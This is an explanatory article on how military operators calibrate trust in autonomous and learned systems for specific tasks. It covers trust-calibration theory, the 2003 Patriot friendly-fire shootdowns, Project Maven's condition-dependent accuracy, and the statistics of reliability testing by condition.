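# How military operators calibrate trust in learned autonomous systems for a specific task

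## What it means to trust a machine for one task

Armed forces use autonomous systems to recognise targets, fly aircraft, steer vehicles and sift sensor data. For each task, someone has to decide how much to rely on the machine, and may rely on one that can't do the task well enough or reject one that can. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for matching a person's trust to a machine's actual ability. The idea comes from studies of people who ran automatic controllers at work, such as pilots, ships' crews and factory operators.

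Many of those older controllers followed rules that engineers had written out, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated practice. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study of AI in military operations, calls AI systems brittle because they do well in one application and adapt badly to another. His example is a game-playing program that beats people at one video game but often cannot carry the skill over to a new game with similar rules. A much smaller change can also make a system perform badly. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a medical classifier that does well on samples like those in its training set but poorly on samples with features that were rare there, although the job looks the same from outside. A target recogniser trained on summer imagery would have the same problem over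 snow. Its operator, the person who decides whether to use it, supervises it or can take over from it, needs to know how it will do over snow, and a good overall record does not show that.

### Trust, reliance and the operator's picture of the machine

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Because this definition includes risk, Jacovi and Miller conclude that an experiment does not measure trust if it asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task with nothing at stake.

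Reliance is what the operator does, such as delegating the task, accepting the machine's advice, checking it, or taking over. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because other factors also affect whether an operator relies on a machine. An operator may trust an automatic system and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so isn't worth the effort. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. A researcher who only counts how often people press the "auto" button has therefore measured reliance, and has to argue separately that trust explains it.

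Lee and See borrow the terms misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley for the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation where it cannot do the job. Lee and See's examples are an Airbus A320 whose pilots let the autopilot fly it into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have done the job, as some paper-mill operators did with their new automatic controllers.

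A machine's trustworthiness is how well and how safely it actually performs under stated conditions. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a conference presentation on AI-flown fighter aircraft, Taylor (2022) defines trustworthiness as how well the autonomy does "in a given situation" and distinguishes this from how well people perceive it to do.

A machine's trustworthiness affects an operator's trust through the operator's mental model, a working picture of what the system does, why it does it and where it fails. According to a 1976 account by Curry and Gai, described in a review of work on failure detection by MITRE, an American research organisation, operators build this picture from training and experience, and they make errors in noticing, identifying or correcting a failure when the picture does not match reality. Lee and See divide the information that can go into it into three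 kinds: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). In their account, trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. This is a problem for learned systems, because they have no written rules to study and their process is hard to inspect. Operators are then likely to rely on whatever performance they happen to have seen or heard about.

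### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See separate three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a machine.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a convoy the US Army has considered, in which soldiers drive the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. The soldiers over-trust the unmanned trucks if they expect them to stop for every obstacle when the trucks miss one in ten. They under-trust the trucks if they halt the column at every pothole to check, even though the trucks almost never miss an obstacle.

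Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. Suppose a recogniser on a drone finds 95% of vehicles in clear air and 55% in blowing dust, but an analyst expects it to find 90% in clear air and 85% in dust. The analyst has noticed that dust matters, but expects a drop of 5 points when the actual drop is 40. This is poor resolution, and it can go unnoticed when the analyst's level of trust looks reasonable on most days.

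Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts separate functions or modes to different degrees. For example, a pilot might rely on an uncrewed escort aircraft to hold formation but not to choose an evasive manoeuvre. With high temporal specificity, trust changes from moment to moment. Lee and See include the adjustment a person should make when a change in context alters what the machine can do. To support this, Taylor's team built a display for a virtual-reality cockpit that showed, in the pilot's helmet view, a running estimate of the chance that the autonomy would win the dogfight in the next 30 seconds, for instance 75%. Taylor reports that the estimate was hard to compute and useful only if it was reliable.

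Task-specific trust is trust in a system for one planned use under stated conditions. *Multi-device trust transfer*, a paper on human-robot interaction, expresses the same idea with a distinction from Jones and Marsh between general trust, which a person has in a system whatever the task, and contextual trust, which the person has in it for one task. General trust is a poor guide to contextual trust when a system does one task well and a similar one badly.

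### A test for over-trust

None of this yet tells an operator, or anyone watching the operator, when trust has gone wrong. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, offer a test built from probabilities. The setting is a series of tasks, each of which the operator can either hand to the machine or do by hand. Four quantities matter:

- P(auto), the probability that the machine will succeed at the task;
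- P(trust), the operator's estimate of P(auto);
- P(man), the probability that the operator will succeed by hand;
- P(self), the operator's estimate of P(man), in other words self-confidence.

The obvious definition of over-trust is P(trust) > P(auto). The trouble is that nobody can observe P(trust) directly, and questionnaires interrupt the work. Okamura and Yamada therefore bring in the operator's own skill:

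- over-trust: P(trust) > P(self) and P(man) > P(auto);
- under-trust: P(trust) < P(self) and P(man) < P(auto).

An operator over-trusts a machine when they think it is better at the task than they are, but it is actually worse. Under-trust is the reverse. An observer can infer what the operator thinks from their behaviour, assuming that people delegate when they think the machine is better and not otherwise. Checking whether the operator is right requires evidence of how well the machine and the human each perform under the present conditions. Okamura and Yamada applied the over-trust half of this test to online volunteers with a simulated drone, and Taylor has since applied the test to dogfights.

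Strictly, the test detects a wrong choice about who should do the task. An operator who thinks the machine succeeds 99% of the time, when it really succeeds 90% of the time, trusts it too much. But if the operator's own success rate is 85%, delegating is still correct, and the test does not count this as over-trust. Another operator might know that the machine succeeds 80% of the time but put their own rate at 75% when it is really 85%. This operator wrongly delegates, and the test counts that as over-trust, although the error is in the operator's estimate of their own skill. Taylor's version of the formulas uses a single figure for the operator's skill in both halves, so it misses this second kind of mistake.

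### One machine, two kinds of mission

Suppose a learned system that flies a reconnaissance aircraft succeeds on 97% of easy missions and 60% of hard ones. These success rates within each kind of task are its conditional reliabilities. Easy missions make up 80% of the total, so its average reliability is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 60% = 89.6%. A human pilot flying the same aircraft by remote control succeeds on 85% of missions of each kind and knows this rate.

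One operator remembers from the test report that the system succeeds on 89.6% of missions. That is higher than the 85% success rate without the system, so this operator delegates every mission, including the hard ones. On hard missions, the system succeeds only 60% of the time, compared with 85% without it. Delegating them therefore meets both conditions for over-trust and lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points.

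A second operator joined the unit during a bad month and has seen the system fly only hard missions. This operator estimates the system's success rate at 60% and flies every mission by hand. On an easy mission, the system succeeds 97% of the time and the operator 85%, so under-trust lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points.

Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. The first operator's figure is correct for the whole mix of missions and the second's is correct for hard ones. Each has applied a true number to a mission it does not describe. Over 1,000 missions the consequences look like this:

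| Who flies | Failures on 800 easy missions | Failures on 200 hard missions | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine, always | 24 | 80 | 104 |
| The human, always | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| The machine on easy missions, the human on hard ones | 24 | 30 | 54 |

Splitting the work between the machine and the pilot by kind of mission roughly halves the failures of the better single policy, even though neither the machine nor the pilot improves. The operator has to tell easy missions from hard ones before take-off, and will sometimes get that wrong. With these numbers, sorting still causes fewer failures than handing everything to the machine as long as the operator misjudges fewer than about a third of the missions of each kind.

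The average also depends on the mix of missions as much as on the machine. If the same unit is sent somewhere half the missions are hard, the system's average falls to 78.5%. An operator going by averages would now refuse it for everything, even though it flies each kind of mission as well as before. The operator would start refusing it when the share of easy missions dropped below about 68%.

Jacovi and Miller consider the extreme case of a model that is right only half the time. If its errors follow a pattern the user can learn, the user has reason to trust it on some cases and not on others. On their account, trusting a model to be correct means knowing what distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a real example of uneven performance, an image-classification task from work by Tejeda and colleagues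 in which people did better than the AI on some images and worse on others.

So far every failure has counted the same. When some failures are more serious than others, the operator should compare expected losses, and the threshold for delegating changes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out the calculation for detection tasks. It uses the miss and false-alarm rates of the human and the machine, how serious each kind of error is, and how common the target is. Suppose one vehicle in ten on a road is hostile. A recogniser misses 5% of the hostile vehicles and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others, while a human analyst misses 20% and raises a false alarm on 3%. The analyst makes about half as many errors in total, but the recogniser is the better choice if a miss is more than 4.2 times as serious as a false alarm. The case for the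 analyst is stronger when false alarms do more harm, for example when one can lead to firing on a friendly truck.

Operators may also have reasons other than accuracy to delegate a task. Okamura and Yamada suggest accounting for these by multiplying the human's success rate by a coefficient below 1. For the convoy, one such reason is safety. Konaev and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that even the partly unmanned version would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. In the reconnaissance example, the coefficient would have to fall to about 0.7 before it made sense to give the machine the hard missions.

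### Whether calibration is the right goal

Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. An operator's trust can therefore match the machine's reliability exactly and still be unwarranted. Their example is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the model may well deserve the trust, but the user would trust it just as much if it got worse. To check whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring it, making the system actually better or worse, and then measuring it again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

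This requires more than calibration does, and for an operator the difference shows up after a change such as a software update or a move to new terrain. The check is limited in practice, because if the experimenters degrade the machine but the operator never gets a chance to see it fail, steady trust shows little about what caused that trust. Jacovi and Miller describe the measurement of unwarranted trust as underdeveloped.

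In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) aim for "satisficing" trust, or trust that is good enough for the current mission, in robots used for search and rescue, emergency services and defence. The amount of trust required changes during the mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building requires little, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians requires a great deal. When trust is too low, the team can raise it, for example by having the robot explain itself. When trust exceeds what the robot's abilities justify, the team can lower it with a warning. The team can also reduce the amount of trust the task requires by giving the robot less autonomy and a human more control.

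This last option is the useful addition because a commander facing the hard reconnaissance mission can put the pilot in control instead of trying to change the pilot's attitude to a machine that fails 40% of the time. The first option is risky because "enough trust to proceed" sets a minimum, and a team that raises trust to that level without improving the machine has produced over-trust. Webb and Hunt guard against this by including trust calibration in the team's preparation before a mission. Their proposal is more an outline than a tested method. Its main experimental support is a study of 22 people, each working with two robots, in which changes in trust correlated with how closely person and robot moved in step.

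Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a different objection to calibration. Comparing trust with trustworthiness requires someone who can say when the machine was right, and goals and options that stay fixed during the comparison. Benk and Sokol accept that many well-defined problems meet these conditions, but argue that researchers have also applied the idea to many that do not. They give an example in which the advice is trustworthy but the user asked about the wrong thing: a hiker follows correct advice about the shortest path, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, and slips and is hurt.

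The objection applies to some military tasks more than others. Somebody can often check afterwards whether a recogniser labelled a vehicle correctly, so calibration suits that task. But people may not agree, even a year later, on whether striking the vehicle at that moment served the commander's purpose. A success rate of 97% doesn't help the operator with that judgement, because nobody has settled what would count as a success.

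## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where soldiers watch the airspace on screens. Its software classified the objects its radar tracked using rules that engineers had programmed, so it was not a learned system. Crews had good reason to trust it for one task, but extending that trust to another task misled them.

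Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

### The two shootdowns

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

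Several things had gone wrong. The programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted IFF code, but had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the crew with only one way to identify the aircraft, and it failed. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

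Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, since its board had statements from British and American witnesses and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

After this, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made the launchers ready again.

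On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them as a ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre did the same. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also took the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. According to the military's summary of its inquiry, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

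According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer directing the battle from the command centre then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the order was in effect an order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. The resulting shot killed the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

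The accounts of this second case conflict. In the summary quoted by the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley's version. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources for it. The military's inquiry found that operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley thinks radar interference created a false track, and that the Patriot missile flew towards this nonexistent target and locked onto the F/A-18. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so a full reconstruction is nearly impossible.

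His sources also describe a near miss about 100 miles to the south, where another battery's screen changed the second F/A-18 from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so they checked the flight data and held fire. The crew at the battery that killed White could have called up the target's speed by pressing a key, but the missiles had launched before anyone did. Two crews are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that a few more seconds could be enough for people to catch the error.

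### Hitting missiles and recognising them

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties.

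Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, even though both figures look excellent. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the shots. To keep friendly aircraft down to 1% of engagements in that traffic, Patriot would have had to fire on no more than about one friendly sortie in 450,000. By contrast, in a mass attack where 100 missiles arrived while 100 friendly aircraft were flying, the 2003 error rate would lead to one wrong shot in about 200 such attacks.

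These rates are rough, because some sorties never passed a Patriot radar and others passed several. They also leave out mistakes that somebody caught. Before the invasion, Riggs saw a contractor burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told him they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. He reports hundreds of false missile tracks over the campaign. If he is right, most of the missile symbols that crews saw were false. Operators needed to know how often a missile symbol was correct, which can't be worked out from a record of destroying real missiles.

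The two tasks also call for different habits. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage the engagement themselves, and hesitating can be deadly. Telling a missile from a friendly aircraft often gets easier with time, and it draws on information from outside the software, such as which weapons the enemy owns and the routes friendly aircraft fly home. A crew can't simply change habits when the task changes, because an aircraft that the software misclassifies appears on the screen as an incoming missile.

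Hawley traces the mismatch to the automatic mode's origins. An engineer at the contractor told him that the company had adapted its logic from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where air traffic is heavier and harder to identify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was to avoid automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for anything else, and the Army trusted it after the war.

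Even that first success was in doubt. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation contradicted this in 1992, according to MIT Technology Review. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public argument that followed. The Army therefore treated a disputed record of shooting down missiles as a reason to trust the system to identify them, a trust that lacked specificity in Lee and See's terms.

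### Hawley's account of the causes

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the branch had got into this position. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had first studied Patriot in the late 1970s, led the work. His team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

By his account, engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without testing whether people could handle it. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the fault, and training and procedures never covered it, so crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Riggs found a similar failure to pass on information closer to the war. According to an internal Army report, a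 battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Training made it harder for crews to notice the fault themselves. They practised fixed drills, and the Army certified them for completing the drills. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the control stations. Hawley argues that operators can't know when to overrule the software unless they understand how it reaches its decisions. The order to make the launchers ready shows how basic the gap in understanding could be, because the order's effect depended on which mode the batteries were in.

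Hawley also describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British inquiry separately found that Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so this is one of the better-supported parts of his account.

Vane asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. Their attention fades, and when something does happen, they don't have the time they need to work out what is going on. A badly trained crew in that position adds nothing, so the system is in effect fully automatic. By 2017 Hawley doubted that anyone knew what training would be adequate for the job.

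Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. By his own account, one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened, which supports his analysis. But he analysed only two incidents, after the fact, and had no differently trained crews to compare. He holds that the crews acted as they had been trained to, but the military's inquiry into the F/A-18 found that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, according to the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain how they broke them.

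### The Defense Science Board's account

The Board listed three shortfalls. The first was the encrypted IFF system, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. The second was communications. Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships could not combine their data into one picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was the way crews operated Patriot, which was largely automatic and, in the Board's view, poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

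Hawley and the Board agree that operators need more control over firing, but they differ on the main obstacle to a correct decision. The Board points to missing information, and most of its remedies are technical, such as working IFF, better data links and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley puts more weight on whether the crew could have used the information. He wants the Army to keep soldiers in the job long enough to get years of practice on hard cases.

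The Board's explanation fits the Tornado well, because a single IFF reply would have prevented the shot. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because two batteries and a command centre did share what they saw, and this made them more confident in a mistake. All three used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weak evidence. A link to a different kind of sensor might have helped, but someone would still have had to doubt the symbol and check.

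### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, overcorrected at first by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile usually arrives before a battery can get permission, so the rule gave up missile defence, which Patriot did well, to prevent errors in the task it did badly. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that.

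The Army's later changes were more selective. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army replaced the standby procedure that had failed over Karbala with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. The Army also increased oversight in the chain of command for firing and added cases like those of 2003 to training. Instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications, and Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepts that Patriot can be wrong.

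The results disappointed him. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews still shot at friendly aircraft too often. His team successfully demonstrated training built on repeated practice with difficult cases, but the Army bought the equipment and left its teaching largely unchanged. In 2017 he reported that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that the old errors came back in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

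### What carries over to learned systems

Most research on trust in machines concerns older automation like Patriot, as Konaev and colleagues note, so applying it to learned systems needs some justification. The problem of rare targets is the same for both. A trained recogniser looking for a few hostile vehicles among thousands of civilian ones will produce many false alarms for each real find unless its error rate is tiny. The failure to pass on known faults and the difficulty of stepping in within seconds also apply to learned systems. Agreement between copies of one trained model is no more reassuring than agreement between Patriot batteries, since the copies share their blind spots.

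Hawley's remedy of teaching crews how the software decides may not carry over to learned systems. The Tornado was lost because a descending aircraft that does not answer an IFF query can meet Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. An instructor can teach crews about that fault, and an engineer can tighten the criteria. A learned recogniser's faults may be impossible to state so simply, and people have to find them by testing it, then test again after each retraining. The difference is only one of degree, though. Engineers had written every rule in Patriot's software, but Riggs watched the manufacturer's trainer explain that he could not get the system to reproduce its false tracks for practice, and the soldiers in Kuwait still had to work out for themselves which missiles were real.

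## Target recognition software that works in some conditions and fails in others

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was correct about 25% of the time, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

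The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence in its own answers, not a test result. Simpson found this confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He said the program did well in perfect conditions but gave no figure, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which of them lowered the accuracy.

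Better-known figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images and targeting. Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. Sources differ on what the 60% covers. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says it is Maven's rate for a tank in good weather. Katie Livingstone's 2026 article for Air Force Times says it is the overall rate for objects of all kinds, and that the rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Her article credits Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

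If 60% is Maven's overall rate and a fifth of the test images showed snow, it was right on 67.5% of the rest. If 60% is its good-weather rate, its overall rate on the same images was 54%. None of the three accounts gives the soldiers' own score in snow, where people presumably do worse too, so we can't tell from these figures whether soldiers or Maven should look for tanks in snow.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Maven, told The Wire China that Maven's staff struggled to measure accuracy, partly because they had no baseline for humans, which is a reason to treat the 84% with care. She also describes how algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks, or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores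 fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after contractors retrained the algorithms on satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, but this took time.

"Accuracy" can mean different things in these accounts. Maven's 60% appears to be the share of tanks it identified. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That figure is the share of alarms that were false. A recogniser can find nearly every tank and still raise mostly false alarms, as Patriot did with missiles.

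### Results since 2025

The Maven figures are at least two years old, and the software has changed since. Newer figures are hard to find, although Maven's use has spread. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that it had more than 20,000 active users, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command now uses it. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, claims progress towards matching or exceeding human accuracy, but it does not break the claim down by terrain or weather. The agency has also begun to accredit models. According to NGA (2024), accreditation examines how a program develops and tests its models. This is useful, but it does not give analysts a success rate for specific conditions such as snow.

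Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. In one case, during the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a success regardless of who was inside, because there was a vehicle where Maven marked one.

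At sea, finding an object may come closer to finding an enemy. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson relays an argument that in a Pacific war, if civilian ships have had time to leave an area, a recogniser that can detect a vessel but not identify it could be good enough. The same software, with the same accuracy, would then be fit for one use and unfit for another.

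Researchers outside the military programmes publish more detail. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained recognisers to identify 40 civilian vehicle models in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground by day or night and in any weather. A recogniser trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, was right on 96.8% of new images from those scenes but 22.8% of images from a factory, a town and woodland. The team that built the image collection met the same problem and reported in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) that it had found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle. These percentages would not carry over exactly to a military recogniser, and *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian data may do poorly on military vehicles.

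Weather can cause a different kind of failure. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested software that detects drones in camera images, using artificial snow, fog and rain. Snow raised the share of drones that the software missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, but the share of alarms that were false hardly changed. A single accuracy figure for each condition would not show this difference. If real snow has the same effect, an operator can trust an alarm in snow about as much as on a clear day, but should be less confident that no drones are present when there is no alarm.

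### From a test record to one mission

A unit can get a more useful figure from a test record than its average if the testers noted the conditions of each trial. The unit splits the record by condition, works out the success rate in each, and weights each rate by how often the planned mission will meet that condition:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the success rate in one condition, each w is that condition's expected share of the mission, and R is the estimated success rate for the whole mission. The reconnaissance example, with its 97% on easy missions and 60% on hard ones, uses this sum.

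Shaya's results by viewing angle give more realistic rates. The table shows the rates for a recogniser trained only on radar images taken at a downward angle of 30°. The share of images at each angle is invented. Suppose the test record holds 1,000 images, most of them taken at 30°, and the mission needs steep views into a town.

| Angle | Accuracy | Share of test record | Share of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
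| 15° | 58.5% | 10% | 0% |
| 30° | 87.8% | 70% | 10% |
| 45° | 71.0% | 10% | 20% |
| 60° | 30.0% | 10% | 70% |
| Weighted accuracy | | 77% | 44% |

The recogniser is right on 77% of the test images, but its expected accuracy on the mission is only 44%. The mission estimate is also less certain because it depends mostly on the 100 images at 60°. Its margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.6 for the average over all 1,000 test images.

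Reweighting depends on a forecast of the mission, which may be wrong. If half the views turn out to be at 60° and 40% at 45°, the estimate rises to 52%. A planner can try several mixes and see whether the decision changes. An opponent can also change the mix on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, against targets that aren't hidden.

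The method also assumes that, within each condition, the cases in the mission resemble those in the test. If the test images at 60° showed trucks parked in the open and the trucks in the mission will be under trees, the 30% is probably too high.

### How many trials it takes

Splitting a test record by condition leaves fewer trials in each, and a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a recogniser identifies all 30 snow images correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 straight successes is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 9.5%, so a failure rate of up to 9.5% can't be ruled out at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do mentally.

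To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If they see one failure, they need 473 trials in total.

A recogniser that is 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, and one that is 99.9% reliable has a 74% chance. A unit that requires a run with no failures will therefore reject some systems that meet its reliability requirement.

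These numbers apply to each condition the unit wants to certify separately. Five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and four viewing angles make 60 combinations, which would need 17,940 clean trials. The images for these trials may not exist. Defense One points out that pedestrians are much easier to photograph from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Developers can generate artificial images, but Shaya warns that simulated radar images still differ from real ones.

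The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates. If testers photograph a single truck 299 times in one pass, the result is therefore closer to one trial than to 299.

### Borrowing from the general record

Suppose the recogniser succeeded in six of ten recorded trials in snow. The raw estimate of its success rate is 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. That interval is too wide to be much use, so an operator may be tempted to include trials from other conditions.

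A Bayesian estimate combines the trials in one condition with a prior, which is a starting estimate weighted as if it came from a chosen number of trials. Suppose the recogniser succeeded in 6 of 10 trials in snow and 90 of 100 elsewhere. If an analyst counts all 100 of the other trials as though they took place in snow, the estimate for snow is (6 + 90) / (10 + 100), or 87%. If the analyst keeps the 90% rate but gives it the weight of only ten trials, the estimate is (6 + 9) / (10 + 10), or 75%.

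The weight given to the recogniser's general record can change whether the recogniser or an unaided analyst looks more accurate in snow. If the analyst is right 84% of the time in snow, the recogniser looks better with the heavier prior and worse with the lighter one. The two are equal when the general record counts as 40 trials.

The weight given to the prior reflects an assumption about how similar the recogniser's performance in snow is to its performance elsewhere, which is what the analyst wanted to find out. Counting all 100 trials amounts to assuming that success rates in different conditions typically lie within about 3 percentage points of 90%, while counting ten implies a spread of about 9 points. Neither assumption comes from the snow trials, yet the formula gives a precise-looking answer with either.

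Results from other conditions can help set the prior's weight, because they show how much the recogniser's success rate varies. If it has scored between 88% and 92% in a dozen different conditions, a heavy prior is reasonable for another ordinary condition. In Shaya's angle results, the rates range from 30% to 88%. A prior fitted to that spread would count for fewer than five trials and put the snow estimate below 70%.

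The snow trials also count against the heavier prior. If the recogniser succeeded 90% of the time in snow, only about one in 80 sets of ten trials would have six or fewer successes. This evidence is weaker if the analyst singled out snow after seeing the poor results. With ten trials in each of 20 conditions, a recogniser that was 90% reliable in all of them would still have about a 23% chance of at least one result that poor.

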